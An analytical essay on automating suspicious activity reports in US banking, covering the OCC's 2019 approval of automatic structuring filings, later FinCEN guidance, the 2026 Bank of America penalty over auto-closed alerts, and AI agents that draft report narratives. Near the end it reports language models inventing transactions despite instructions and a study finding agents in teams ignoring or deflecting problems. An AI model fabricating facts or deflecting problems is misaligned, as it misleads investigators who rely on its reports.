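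A report that software fills in with dates and amounts may give the police less than they want. *SAR Quality Over Quantity* (2026) is an interview by the law firm Adams and Reese with Maisha Horton, a senior criminal investigator at the US tax agency. Horton says that cash deposits alone are not illegal and that whether structuring is suspicious depends on context. She most values a narrative that explains why the bank was worried and shows that it considered other explanations. Software that copies dates and amounts can't provide that narrative, because nobody has considered other explanations.

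The one exception is alerts that come from branch employees, where a person has noticed the customer even though nobody has investigated. The software would copy the employee's note into the report, and that note could be more useful than the rest of the form. A cashier might have heard the customer ask how much he could pay in "without the paperwork", which is direct evidence of his purpose. According to FinCEN's *Report on Outreach to Large Depository Institutions*, all the banks FinCEN visited said that their best leads in branch banking came from front-line staff and relationship managers, not from automated monitoring.

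The bank proposed six guardrails.

| What triggers the guardrail | When | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The customer has any alert that is not about structuring | Before filing | An investigator takes the case |
| The bank has reported the customer before | Before filing | An investigator takes the case |
| Other high-risk activity happened close to the deposits, such as a wire to or from certain foreign jurisdictions | Before filing | An investigator takes the case |
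| The account sets off another alert of any type within 90 days | After filing | A person reviews the old and the new transactions together |
| The police ask for the data behind the report | After filing | A person investigates, and the bank files a new or amended report if necessary |
| The bank picks the report for sample testing | After filing | A person checks whether the report lacks information, and the bank amends it if so |

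Only the first three can stop a report. By the time any of the others applies, FinCEN already has it.

The bank had offered sample testing for a trial period. Gould wanted the bank's plans for the whole new process to include quality checks after filing, and the OCC expected the bank to keep reviewing the system for as long as it ran.

### Why the OCC thought its rule allowed this

A national bank reports suspicious activity under both OCC and FinCEN rules, which share the phrase "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect". Gould accepted that this phrase generally requires a bank to look into a transaction before deciding whether to report it. But he argued that how closely the bank must look may vary with the activity, since some kinds of suspicion are harder to judge than others.

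Gould relied mainly on a difference between two clauses of the rule. The clause on evading the Bank Secrecy Act requires only a reason to suspect. The clause on transactions with no apparent lawful purpose, or out of character for the customer, also requires that the bank know of no reasonable explanation "after examining the available facts". He inferred that a report under the second clause needs further investigation after the alert, while a report under the first may not. Several deposits close together, all below the reporting threshold, may give an objective reason to suspect structuring, and software can detect them from their amounts and frequency. A person might need to decide whether a departure from a customer's habits is suspicious.

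This is a persuasive reading of the rule. Lawyers normally assume that drafters who put a requirement in one clause and left it out of the next did so on purpose. The reading also fits the low standard for filing.

It is less persuasive as an account of the judgement involved. Gould wrote that an automated process is less prone to error with structuring because the underlying judgements lack complexity. The pattern is simple, but the offence depends on the customer's purpose, and amounts and dates are only indirect evidence of that. Gould came close to conceding this in a footnote, where he wrote that a bank may rebut the suspicion through a manual investigation. The investigator's main job in a structuring case is therefore to look for an innocent explanation, and automatic filing omits that step.

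Gould warned that without a more involved review, suspicious activity might go unreported, so he allowed automatic filing only if strong controls removed the higher-risk transactions first. He also mentioned incomplete forms, backlogs of alerts and reports of little use to the police, but he did not explicitly mention the risk of reporting an innocent customer.

A second OCC rule requires each bank to have a compliance programme that is "reasonably designed" to meet its reporting duties. A bank could file every required report and still break this rule, for example if nobody regularly evaluated and updated the software, so people would remain responsible for the system after they stopped deciding cases.

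In the approval, Gould anticipated that the bank might later add other accounts, automate other types of report or change the guardrails, and he did not tell it to seek permission again. The bank would need suitable controls, and the OCC would monitor the changes through its ordinary supervision. But the argument from the two clauses would not cover a report about a transaction with no apparent lawful purpose.

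### Four customers with the same deposits

Suppose four customers each deposit $9,400 in cash on Monday, $9,200 on Wednesday and $9,600 on Friday into a personal account at this bank. The restaurant owner made the same deposits, but into a business account, so the process wouldn't cover her and an investigator would take her case. The limit to consumer accounts may be the proposal's best protection for innocent people, because a restaurant has an everyday reason to deposit thousands of dollars in cash every other day and most private individuals don't.

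Alan sells stolen phones. He splits his cash deposits because a friend told him that banks report those over $10,000. The bank has no other alert on him and has never reported him, so the software correctly files a report. The police learn from it that he made three deposits. An investigator might have asked how a man with an office job got $28,200 in cash, and given the police a lead to the stolen phones.

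Beth wires money on Saturday to a country that the bank treats as high-risk, so her alert leaves the automatic process and goes to an investigator. The investigator may find that she is paying smugglers, or that she is paying for her father's operation with cash her relatives brought her during the week. If she can show that the money is for the operation, the bank may well decide not to report her.

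Carlos has no foreign wires, but the bank reported him three years ago, which is enough to exclude him from automatic filing. An investigator instead compares the old report with the new deposits, which may reveal a scheme that has run for years or suggest that the bank was wrong about him the first time.

Dora owns a gift shop but has no business account, so she deposits the shop's cash into her personal account. In the week before Christmas, she takes in more cash than in the rest of the winter and deposits it every second evening. She has no wire transfers, earlier reports or other alerts. The software reports her, and nobody reviews the case before or after. Except for her occupation, if the bank has recorded it, the bank's records show the same thing for Dora as for Alan.

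Anything that makes a customer look worse, such as Beth's wire or Carlos's earlier report, also triggers a review by a person who might clear them. Dora gets no such review because her record is clean.

This is because the three guardrails that apply before filing are meant to catch signs of a bigger crime, so that a serious launderer doesn't end up as a thin report about cash deposits. They help an innocent customer only by accident. Under the process described in the letter, an earlier report takes a customer out of automatic filing, but an earlier alert that a reviewer closed does not. If a reviewer rang Dora last December, heard about the Christmas trade and closed the alert, the software would still report her this December, because no guardrail uses what the reviewer found out.

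The 90-day guardrail does more for honest customers, but only after a first report has been filed. If Dora's shop were busy all year, her deposits would soon set off a second alert, and a person would have to review the old and new transactions together. That reviewer could decide against a second report, but the first would remain on file, because the letter allows for amending reports and doesn't describe a way to withdraw them. Dora's shop is busy only at Christmas, so there is no second alert to prompt this review.

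A police request would also lead a person to look at her case, but only after a detective was already interested in her, and such requests are rare. In a survey the Bank Policy Institute published in 2018, eight banks answered a question about how many of their SARs led to any follow-up from the police, and the median was about 4%. That figure covers all kinds of SARs, and the share for routine structuring may be lower.

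Sample testing might happen to include Dora's report, but the tester checks whether a report should have contained more information, and hers may be complete. A bank could easily also ask testers whether an investigator would have filed the report at all. That would make the sample far more useful, since it would at least show how many reports are like Dora's.

### How many people like Dora?

The published letter doesn't show how often the bank's investigators ended up filing on alerts of this kind, so nobody outside the bank can work out how many customers would get a different result without them. If investigators filed on 98 of every 100 alerts, removing them would change the result for two customers in 100, but if they filed on only 50, it would change for half.

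General figures give only a rough idea. The Bank Policy Institute reported that about 19% of money-laundering alerts become cases, and FinCEN assumes that 42% of cases end in a report. Multiplying the two gives about eight reports per hundred alerts:

0.19 × 0.42 ≈ 0.08

A bank that filed on all its alerts would then send about twelve times as many reports as before. This surely exaggerates the effect for structuring. The institute warned that its alerts and its cases did not cover the same activity, and a bank would presumably automate the patterns on which its staff almost always file. Still, the choice of patterns matters more than any of the guardrails, because a pattern that is harmless when it only prompts an inquiry can be much too broad when it automatically triggers a report.

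The bank could also add checks for innocent explanations. It could send an alert to a person if the customer's recorded job involves handling cash, or if a reviewer has accepted an explanation for similar deposits before. It could also have the software ask the customer where the money came from. But launderers can claim to be shopkeepers too, and an automatic question about cash would tip off some of them.

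Still, there is a fair case for the process. Gould expected it to make structuring reports more consistent, perhaps get them to the police sooner, and free investigators for complicated schemes. And if a reviewer would have filed without contacting the customer, Dora is no worse off when software files the report instead.

### What the OCC withheld

Besides a legal opinion, the bank had asked to develop the system in a "regulatory sandbox", a trial in which OCC staff would have full access and could take part, but the OCC would not cite the bank for violations or fine it. Gould refused to grant the sandbox or any other forbearance, but he offered regular discussions and prompt feedback while the bank built and tested the system. Even under the approved process, an individual report could break the rules, for example if the software left a required field empty.

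He also declined to speak for FinCEN. The bank had written to FinCEN separately for a ruling or an exemption, which it needed because satisfying the OCC's rule does not satisfy FinCEN's. The two rules are worded so similarly that Gould's argument should apply to both, but FinCEN could interpret its own rule differently. FinCEN also writes the form and its instructions, so among regulators it makes the final decision on whether a narrative made up of copied data is good enough.

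Gould gave no view on whether the safe harbour protects a bank that files automatically, and left the question to FinCEN, which has authority to interpret the Bank Secrecy Act.

The statute's wording mostly favours the bank, since it does not mention suspicion by an employee. Federal appeals courts have disagreed, however, about whether it implicitly requires some suspicion. In *Lopez v. First Union National Bank* (1997), the Eleventh Circuit held that a bank must have a good-faith suspicion before it discloses a customer's information. In *Lee v. Bankers Trust* (1999), the Second Circuit found no such condition in the text.

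Automatic filing is probably safe on the second view. On the first, a court would have to decide whose suspicion counts when nobody has looked at the customer. The bank could name the people who chose the patterns and argue that they suspected, in good faith, anyone who would match those patterns. But they would have suspected a type of customer before Dora had deposited any money, which resembles the "suspicion of suspicion" that German lawyers object to in criminal procedure.

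Such a lawsuit is unlikely in any single case, since the report is secret and Dora won't hear of it. A bank's lawyers would worry more that a badly chosen pattern could produce thousands of wrong reports before anyone notices.

### No record of a bank that uses it

FinCEN publishes some of its answers to individual enquirers. *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005), for instance, is a letter to an unnamed correspondent about how far banks must monitor for structuring. FinCEN does not seem to have published a reply to the 2019 request. It may have answered privately, or the bank may have dropped the matter.

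There is no public record that the bank switched the system on. *Greenlighting Bank's AML Automation Proposal*, an article on the exchange by the consultancy Treliant, describes only a plan. The Bank Policy Institute wrote in 2021 that the OCC's letter had already encouraged its members to develop new approaches, but it named no bank and gave no example. In the same submission, it urged regulators to publish the exemptions they grant, with the bank's consent and confidential details removed. This suggests that publication was not routine, so the lack of a public record for this system is weak evidence about whether the bank used it. Leffer and Sommerer's remark that automatic filing was not happening may well be correct for the United States, but nobody has published evidence to confirm it.

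Several public bodies have meanwhile moved towards the idea without putting it into effect. In October 2019, the month the OCC published Gould's letter, an advisory group of banks, regulators and police that reports to the Treasury endorsed a recommendation to support automation for frequent, simple reports. FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering Program Effectiveness* (2020) lists the recommendation, with a footnote explaining that this does not commit any agency to anything.

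Congress went further in the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021. The Act added a paragraph to the reporting statute, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 31, §5318*, that directs the Treasury to establish streamlined processes, including automated ones, for filing noncomplex kinds of report. Structuring is among the activities the Treasury must consider. Such a process would probably also settle the safe-harbour question, because a bank using it would be filing as the Treasury had prescribed. FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering Act 2020*, a web page tracking work under the Act, includes a proposed pilot for sharing SARs, but there is no sign so far of a rule that creates automated filing.

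The OCC then gave itself the power, effective May 2022, to exempt banks from its own reporting rule. The rule's text, *Exemptions to Suspicious Activity Report Requirements* (Federal Register, 2022), mentions "automated or limited investigation processes" among the innovations the OCC had in view. It says these processes should depend on the complexity and risk of the transaction and have appropriate safeguards. But a bank that wants an exemption must still apply separately to FinCEN, as the ABA Banking Journal (2022), a trade publication, noted. The Bank Policy Institute had argued that approval from a bank's main regulator should be enough.

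A bank therefore has a plausible legal argument and one regulator's agreement, but it is very uncertain whether FinCEN would agree. The system is fairly easy to build, but a cautious compliance officer would still want FinCEN's answer in writing before dismissing the investigators.

### The 2025 answers

The closest thing to an answer came six years later, in a footnote in FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued jointly with the OCC and three other regulators. The document states that cash deposits near $10,000 do not by themselves oblige a bank to report. The footnote adds that nothing in that answer should be read to conflict with Letter 1166 or with banks' ability to use suitably tailored automated monitoring.

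The two documents are hard to reconcile, and the regulators did not explain how both can hold. Gould argued that a run of deposits just below the threshold may itself give a bank an objective reason to suspect structuring, and that a bank with such a reason must report. Under the 2025 answer, such deposits alone create no duty to report.

They could be reconciled if the bank's patterns contain more than amounts and dates. Gould referred to "other considerations" without listing them. Software can detect, for example, that a customer went to the trouble of visiting three branches in one afternoon. Automatic filing would then be lawful for patterns that suggest a purpose, and Dora's deposits, all made at one branch on her way home, shouldn't trigger it.

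The other reading is that the answer concerns only what banks must file, so they are free to file more. Most of the automatic reports would then be voluntary. The safe harbour also covers voluntary reports, but this reading weakens the case for building the system, because a bank could save just as much work by not reporting these customers at all.

The footnote shows that FinCEN knew of Gould's letter and wanted to leave it in place, but the footnote does not amount to approval. FinCEN did not adopt the letter's reasoning, and the answers do not address the safe harbour.

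Banks had come to believe that after filing a report they must review the customer again to see whether the activity had continued. In another answer, the regulators said that no separate review, manual or otherwise, is necessary if the bank's ordinary controls can pick up further suspicious activity. A bank that copied the 2019 process today might therefore want to drop the review that follows a second alert within 90 days. That review is the guardrail most likely to lead someone to look at an honest shopkeeper's case. Gould also counted it among the reasons for his conclusion, so a bank without it would have a weaker claim to rely on the letter.

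Officials who discussed the answers with bankers did not suggest that banks could stop reporting structuring. Christina Cornell-Pape of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation said in the ABA Banking Journal (2025) that banks still file, but need not look through transactions by hand if their automated system flags nothing. Her attitude to automation is more relaxed than Gould's, but she was reassuring banks about transactions the software does not flag, while he required people to take responsibility for the alerts it raises.

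### The 2026 proposal

In April 2026 FinCEN (2026) proposed a new rule on compliance programmes, which it described as a fundamental reform. Banks would direct more of their effort to higher-risk customers and activities and less to the rest. Once a bank had properly set up its programme, its regulator could take certain actions only for the most serious failures in running it, and would have to consult FinCEN first.

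The proposal encourages automation in general terms. One of its aims is to reward banks for innovative work that produces demonstrable results, including effective use of "artificial intelligence, federated learning, or other advanced monitoring tools" (quoted in *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss). Federated learning lets several banks train a model together without pooling their customers' data. Another law firm, Pillsbury, reads the proposal as an attempt to remove banks' disincentives to using such tools. The consultancy K2 Integrity, however, lists the effective use of AI among the reforms that the proposal does not cover.

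A bank can have excellent monitoring tools for raising alerts and still leave every filing decision to a person. FinCEN's one-page summary of the main changes, published with the proposal, does not mention filing without an investigation.

The proposal could still make automatic filing easier in two ways. First, banks would have less reason to fear punishment for a few bad reports if regulators pursued only serious failures. Second, regulators might relax model risk management, the guidance under which banks test and document their statistical models. In a fact sheet, FinCEN (2026) says it shares the industry's doubts about applying this guidance to anti-money-laundering programmes and plans to work on them with the banking regulators. Lighter testing would save banks money. But if software files the reports, most of the remaining human judgement lies in testing that software, and Gould's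 approval depended on the bank doing so regularly.

The rule is not yet in force. Comments closed on 9 June 2026, and the Federal Reserve, which had not joined the other banking regulators in April, issued a matching proposal in July. In late October, Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described the rules as proposals, and no final version seems to have followed. FinCEN has suggested that its rule take effect 12 months after it becomes final, so it is unlikely to apply to banks before the end of 2027.

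By then fewer banks may want what the unnamed bank asked for in 2019, which was to save its investigators' time by reporting every customer who matched a pattern. The 2025 answers offer an easier way to save the same time. Norton Rose Fulbright's *FinCEN and federal banking agencies issue clarifying FAQs on suspicious activity* advises banks to check whether their systems treat any transaction near $10,000 as inherently suspicious, and suggests they may recalibrate those that do. A bank that follows this advice will file fewer reports about people like Dora. It may also stop raising alerts about some people like Alan, and then no investigator will see their deposits and the bank will not report them to FinCEN.

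## Bank of America and the alerts that no person saw

On 13 October 2026 the U.S. Treasury announced penalties of more than $1.21 billion against Bank of America, the second-largest bank in the country. The main problem was that, for years, the bank's software had scored its alerts and automatically closed the ones that scored too low. No investigator saw them, although the bank's own tests showed that many warranted a report.

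The unnamed bank that wrote to the OCC in 2019 asked whether it could let software file reports. But a bank doesn't need a regulator's permission to choose settings that close alerts, and customers don't complain about alerts their bank ignores.

### Twenty points

The bank calls its monitoring system Event Processor. Merrill Lynch, its brokerage arm, relied on the same system, and the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026), in which the US securities regulator settled a smaller case against Merrill in June, describes how it worked:

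1. Monitoring programs raised alerts, which the bank called events. Employees could also refer suspicious activity by hand, and the software treated their referrals as events too.
2. The software collected related events into a group and gave the group a risk score.
3. If the score reached 20, the group became a case and went to an investigator.
4. If the score stayed below 20, nobody investigated. The score could still rise if related events came in.
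5. After 13 months, the events in a group that had not become a case "retired", and nobody ever looked into them.

An employee's referral could therefore expire like an automated alert. Even a cashier's note about a customer who wanted to avoid the paperwork could sit in a group with 15 points until it retired.

The score depends on weights, the points the bank assigns to each risk factor. In an invented example, a bank gives 12 points for repeated cash deposits just below $10,000, 8 for using several branches in one day, and 10 for a wire to a high-risk country. Alan, who sells stolen phones, now spreads his cash over three branches in an afternoon. He scores 12 + 8 = 20, so an investigator opens his case. Then someone at the bank lowers the weight for using several branches from 8 to 7.

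| What the customer does | Old score | New score | Does anyone investigate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small cash deposits at one branch | 12 | 12 | No, as before |
| Small cash deposits at several branches | 20 | 19 | No longer |
| Small cash deposits at one branch, and a risky wire | 22 | 22 | Yes, as before |
| Small cash deposits at several branches, and a risky wire | 30 | 29 | Yes, as before |

Alan no longer appears in the investigators' queue, nor does any other customer who spreads cash over several branches but does nothing else to raise an alert. Whoever changed the weight probably never saw Alan's name and did not decide that he was innocent. If a director asks whether the bank has raised the threshold, the truthful answer is no, because it is still 20.

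According to Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026), a legal summary of FinCEN's order, the bank's internal tests repeatedly showed that certain high-risk factors earned just one point. If the points simply added up, a customer with only such alerts would have needed 20 of them in 13 months to reach an investigator.

### What the bank's own tests showed

To check whether a threshold is too high, a bank can have investigators work through a sample of groups that scored just below it. The share that ends in a report is called the SAR yield. If the yield is close to zero, the threshold causes the bank to miss very few reports.

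Bank of America and Merrill ran such tests regularly. Groups just below 20 points had yields of 38% to 45%, according to Legal 500. FinCEN assumes that 42% of the cases banks open end in a report, so the groups that nobody at Bank of America investigated were about as likely to warrant one as the cases banks normally investigate. The SEC found that yields were in some instances higher below the threshold than above it, and that the bank had evidence of the problem by April 2020.

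These errors were common enough to find by sampling closed alerts, which is a poor way to find rare errors. At a yield of 40%, a random sample of ten groups has a 99% chance of containing at least one that needed a report (1 − 0.6^10 ≈ 0.994). The tests found the errors, but the bank kept the threshold at 20 until December 2023.

FinCEN attributed the original choice of 20 to "stakeholder judgment", which seems to mean that people with an interest in the system agreed on a number. In 2021 the bank recalibrated the weights, lowering them overall. Legal 500 reports that the bank framed the recalibration around "case load reduction", with a "permissible" loss of SARs.

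For most of the period, the bank had no objective limit on how many reportable cases it was prepared to miss, so it had nothing to measure a "permissible" loss against. Permitting some loss is not outrageous in itself, because every threshold misses some cases, and a bank that admits this and sets a limit is more honest than one that doesn't.

In 2023 a test again exposed gaps in the system. The bank's global head of financial crimes at the time told a senior manager to repeat the test, and the second test found that Event Processor was "working as intended". Repeating a test can be reasonable because samples vary, but a bank that repeats only the tests whose results it dislikes will make its system look better than it is.

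### When the threshold came down

After lowering the threshold, the bank reviewed groups that had previously scored too low and found nearly 8,900 reports that it should have filed, covering almost $4 billion of transactions. The Treasury says the bank reported more than $5 billion of transactions late. That total presumably includes the almost $4 billion, so the two figures shouldn't be added. Both cover suspicious transactions, and some of the customers may well have been innocent.

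The bank expected the new settings to produce about 16,000 more investigations a month and to require 750 more staff, according to UA.News' *Bank of America was fined $1.2 billion for systemic violations* (2026). This would have doubled the number of investigations. Each new employee would have handled about 21 a month, or one per working day. Some of the 750 may have been managers or checkers, but FinCEN's general allowance of 20 minutes to consider a new case still looks much too short for a bank of this size.

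The forecast of 16,000 additional investigations a month is hard to reconcile with the 8,900 missed reports. If one in ten of those investigations had ended in a report, the bank would have filed 1,600 more reports a month and passed 8,900 within six months, but the old threshold was in place for years. The forecast may have been too high, the share of investigations that end in a report may have fallen quickly at scores further below 20 points, or the review may have covered only some of the old groups. FinCEN has ordered the bank to have a third party search again for suspicious transactions that the bank missed, so 8,900 is probably a minimum.

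Crowley and Priamursky (2026) report in *What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy* that the OCC found that from 2019 to 2023 the bank never escalated between 18% and 44% of the suspicious activity its system had captured, and that in 2024 about 200,000 alerts were waiting without an investigator.

The backlog came after the bank had lowered its threshold. Probably the new settings were sending investigators the alerts that the old ones had hidden, and the bank hadn't hired enough people to read them. The alerts went unread under both settings, but a manager can count the alerts in a backlog and an examiner can ask about them, whereas the queue still looks healthy when a group retires at 19 points.

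### Other ways to lose an alert

Crowley and Priamursky also describe two shortcuts in the bank's systems. One set the risk factors for structuring and cash machines to zero for certain "exempt" customers. They don't explain the exemption, but they presumably mean customers exempt from currency transaction reports. US rules let banks stop filing these reports on some established businesses that regularly take in large amounts of cash. That would partly justify the shortcut, because customers have little reason to split deposits if the bank doesn't report their cash. But a business can still launder money through an exempt account, and unusual use of cash machines may be one of the few signs of it.

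The other shortcut applied to payments the bank had stopped for checking. Once an analyst had cleared an alert as a false positive, the software automatically released later payments whose alerts matched the same criteria. This probably concerned sanctions screening, not SARs. The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, found 475 apparent violations at the bank. Legal 500 attributes the violations to problems such as poorly calibrated alerts and late updates to watchlists.

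Bank of America's software could repeat an analyst's mistake indefinitely, because no person checked whether the original clearance had been right or still applied. The 2019 process had the opposite fault, since it would not take into account a reviewer's earlier decision to clear Dora, the gift-shop owner. A sensible system would apply past clearances for a limited time.

Changing the threshold could not have helped with transactions that never raised an alert. FinCEN found that tens of billions of dollars in cheques, money orders and similar instruments from high-risk customers went effectively unmonitored. For several years, more than a third of the bank's investigations began because of a subpoena, a police inquiry or another outside prompt. Reports from these investigations can still help the police, but they rarely identify a suspect the police didn't already know about.

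### Who was held liable

FinCEN fined Bank of America $1.2 billion, and the OCC fined it $750 million, the OCC's largest penalty ever. FinCEN counts the OCC's penalty toward its own, so the bank owes the two agencies $1.2 billion in total, plus $11.6 million to OFAC. According to IBTimes Australia's *Bank of America Hit With $1.2 Billion Penalty Over Money Laundering Failures*, FinCEN's penalty is the third largest in the Treasury's history, after those against the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and TD Bank.

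In FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), the bank admits that it wilfully violated the Bank Secrecy Act between January 2018 and July 2025. It admits that its compliance programme was inadequate, that it didn't sufficiently check accounts it held for foreign financial institutions, and that it failed to file SARs. "Wilfully" has a weaker meaning here than in ordinary speech. The government need only show reckless disregard or wilful blindness, not that anyone knew they were breaking the law or meant to do harm.

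This definition matters for automatic closure because it sets a weaker standard, under which the government can rely on what people knew about the system. If the government had to find an employee who knew about Alan's deposits and chose to ignore them, it would always fail, because no employee knew about them.

The SEC reasoned similarly about Merrill. It held that because of the tests, Merrill "knew, suspected or had reason to suspect" that some groups below 20 points would lead to reports if someone investigated them. This knowledge was purely statistical, since nobody at Merrill could have said which groups. But a 40% chance that a group deserves a report is a good reason to have someone look at it.

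The regulators treated the missing reports as violations even though the 30-day filing period normally starts only after a review. On a literal reading, a bank that never reviewed an alert could never be late, and the SEC's reasoning also closes that loophole.

Merrill paid $7.5 million and neither admitted nor denied the findings. It was the firm's third such case since 2017, according to InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine* (2026). Merrill had relied on its parent's software, but the SEC held Merrill fully responsible for its own reports. A small bank that buys its monitoring from a vendor should expect to be held responsible in the same way.

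No penalties against the people who chose the settings have been made public so far. FinCEN can fine individuals for wilful violations, but the penalties announced in October were against the bank. *OCC Fines Bank of America $750M and American Express $350M in October* (2026) also lists the OCC's bans that month on two individuals, both junior employees of other banks who had embezzled money, in one case about $292,000. The Justice Department brought charges alongside the Binance and TD Bank penalties but brought none here, as the Greek newspaper Proto Thema noted in *Πρόστιμο μαμούθ $1,2 δισ. στην Bank of America*. Shareholders bear the cost, about 17 cents a share.

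The bank replied that it had invested billions of dollars in technology and assigned thousands of employees to fighting financial crime, according to Hindustan Times' *Bank of America fined $1.21 billion as regulators cite failures*. It also said it files hundreds of thousands of SARs every year, which is probably its best defence. If it files at least 200,000, the 8,900 missed reports are less than 5% of one year's total. But the 8,900 include only those the bank found in its own review, and the bank's size doesn't explain why it left the threshold unchanged after seeing the tests.

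Other firms have had similar trouble. The OCC fined American Express $350 million, partly for filing SARs late. In August 2026, according to the law firm Troutman, FinCEN fined a broker-dealer $125 million after the company's automated monitoring missed more than 50,000 foreign currency wires. FinCEN had already told the broker-dealer in 2018 to fix the system.

### Did the automation fail?

Some lawyers read the case as a warning about technology. Jarvis (2026), in *BofA's $1.2B AML Fine Shows Perils Of Tech Overreliance*, writes that the case has alerted compliance officers to the danger of running monitoring systems without proper oversight or investigators with real authority. Crowley and Priamursky say it is unclear whether the bank used AI, and they describe its systems as following fixed rules programmed by people. They argue that if rules anyone can read could fail for nearly seven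 years, AI tools that are harder to validate must be riskier still.

This argument is weakened by the fact that opacity didn't cause the failure at Bank of America. The bank's testers could see that certain weights were too low and that many groups below 20 points deserved a report. The same kind of test works on a neural network, because investigators can examine a sample of the alerts it scored low without understanding the scores. A neural network would make the cause of such a failure harder to find, but the bank already knew the cause.

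There is strong evidence for the alternative reading, that managers fitted the settings to the staff they had. The bank described its 2021 recalibration in terms of caseload, and it expected to need 750 more people once it lowered the threshold. FinCEN concluded that the bank had probably saved hundreds of millions of dollars in compliance costs. Assuming $100,000 a year each, 750 people would have cost $75 million a year, or $450 million over the six years from 2018 to 2023, which is consistent with FinCEN's figure.

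The penalty is more than twice that amount, so in hindsight the saving was not worth it. But a manager in 2021 was comparing a definite cost in that year's budget with a penalty that might never come and that shareholders would pay.

Staffing doesn't explain everything. Some groups below the threshold had higher yields than some above it, so the bank could have adjusted the weights to find more reportable cases with the same number of investigators. Incompetence seems a better explanation for this part. According to *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026), the OCC found that the officer in charge of compliance and the staff lacked sufficient skills and expertise, and that the bank's auditors had missed long-standing problems.

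So the software worked roughly as configured, and the failure was mostly in how people configured it and responded to the tests. Still, having more people review the alerts might not have been enough. Legal 500 describes two customers in the online car auction business that received more than 680,000 money orders between October 2020 and May 2025. Many had consecutive numbers and round amounts that came to just under $3,000, the point at which the buyer must show identification. The pattern matched a known scheme in which criminals buy cars with illegal money and export them.

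Bank staff did read the alerts on one of the two customers, and by 2022 they had worked through more than 100 cases on it. Compliance staff sensibly recommended closing its accounts because they couldn't tell where its money came from, but they lacked the power to close them. The team that managed the relationship objected that the customer was "a large and valued client", and in March 2023 the bank adopted a plan to reduce the risk instead.

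As the OCC's chief counsel in 2019, Jonathan Gould made regular testing a condition of automatic filing. He later imposed the record $750 million penalty as head of the agency. Bank of America had tested its software regularly, so requiring banks to test is not enough unless they must also respond to the results.

The OCC tried to create such a duty in its *Consent Order* (2024), which the bank accepted that December without admitting or denying the findings. The order requires the bank to document how it sets and adjusts its thresholds, and to record the key facts behind each decision not to file. The threshold requirement matters more for automatic closure, because nobody makes an individual decision about a group that stops at 19 points. Independent validation must also lead to a written report to the board on every instance in which faulty settings kept potentially suspicious activity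 from review, and on what the bank did about it. A director who receives that report can no longer plausibly claim ignorance. More than a year after the bank accepted the order, the OCC found that the bank was still failing to escalate potentially suspicious activity to its investigators.

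## AI agents that investigate alerts and draft reports

When Bank of America lowered its threshold, it expected to need 750 more people to handle the extra cases. A bank today can try giving much of that work to AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a database search, and chooses its own next step until it has finished a task. Given an alert, it can collect the customer's records, search the news, work out what the pattern might mean and write the narrative. Unlike the software in the OCC's 2019 letter, which only copied dates and amounts into a form, an agent also gives reasons, so its narrative reads as though a person had investigated.

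Rimon, Shabana and Seelig (2024) wrote in *With Precautions, AI Can Help With Suspicious Activity Filings* that the decision to file was still "squarely a task for compliance staff and leadership". Most designers accept this, at least formally. Their agents do the work up to the decision, and a person approves the result.

In *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026) asked 17 experts from the US financial sector for their top uses of AI. Filing SARs was one of the six uses they collected, all of them internal. The experts seemed to regard anything that directly affects customers as riskier, because the industry "can't get it wrong" with them. However, filing a SAR is internal only in the sense that the customer never sees the report.

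### Co-Investigator AI

In *Co-Investigator AI*, Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025) first tried a simpler approach, giving case data directly to language models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 and asking for a narrative. The models did well on simple cases, but on cases with several suspects and long transaction histories they invented interactions and transactions, even when instructed to add nothing. Checking the drafts then took investigators as much time as the models had saved.

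Those models are now several generations old. Naik and colleagues responded by dividing the work among specialised components, which handle an alert roughly in this order:

1. A data layer turns the transactions, account details and risk signals into structured summaries.
2. A privacy filter masks names and other sensitive details before any text goes to an outside language model. It restores them in the draft so that the investigator can read it.
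3. A crime-type agent looks for risk indicators and uses conventional statistical models to rank the crimes that might explain them.
4. A planning agent decides which specialists to start. There are seven, which look for payment fraud, unusual volumes, risky countries, suspicious messages, odd locations, misused accounts and patterns of disputed payments.
5. An external intelligence agent searches sources such as negative news, sanctions lists and regulators' warnings.
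6. A narrative agent combines the findings into a draft and sets out its reasoning.
7. A validation agent compares the draft's amounts, dates and names with the original data, and its claims with the specialists' findings.
8. A feedback agent takes in the investigator's corrections and uses them for the next version.

The system also keeps a memory of current rules, past narratives and the typical signs of each crime.

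The investigator reads the draft, edits it in a secure editor and can ask for more searches. Naik and colleagues say they avoided an "approve-and-go" system and meant the drafts to need human work. But their design doesn't appear to require the investigator to open the underlying records.

None of the seven specialists has the job of finding an innocent explanation. Before the narrative agent starts, the system ranks possible crimes and searches for bad news about the customer. The validation agent can catch a wrong amount or a specialist's finding that the draft omits, but it is much less likely to notice a missing explanation that no specialist looked for.

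Dividing the work also gives errors more chances to enter. If each of the eight steps went right 98% of the time, independently of the others, about 15% of cases would contain at least one error (1 − 0.98^8 ≈ 0.15), unless a later step caught it. Agents can't always be relied on to catch errors. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) found that on software and consulting tasks, agents in teams checked less than a single agent did and more often ignored or deflected problems. Mutual criticism didn't reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead did. Co-Investigator AI makes one agent responsible for checking, which is closer to having a safety lead.

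Naik and colleagues tested the drafts in two ways. In the first, software compared them with narratives by human investigators, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judged how similar they were in meaning. The researchers describe the scores as consistently high but give no figures. The comparison used narratives from SARs, so it presumably included no customers the bank had decided not to report. A draft could also score lower for mentioning an innocent explanation that the human investigator had missed.

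In the second test, six experienced investigators from a global fintech company rated drafts from 1 to 5. Naik and colleagues don't state how many drafts the investigators rated. The average rating was 3.52 for completeness and 3.06 for efficiency. These averages are 70% and 61% of the maximum rating, and the paper concludes that the drafts are 70% complete and save investigators around 61% of their time.

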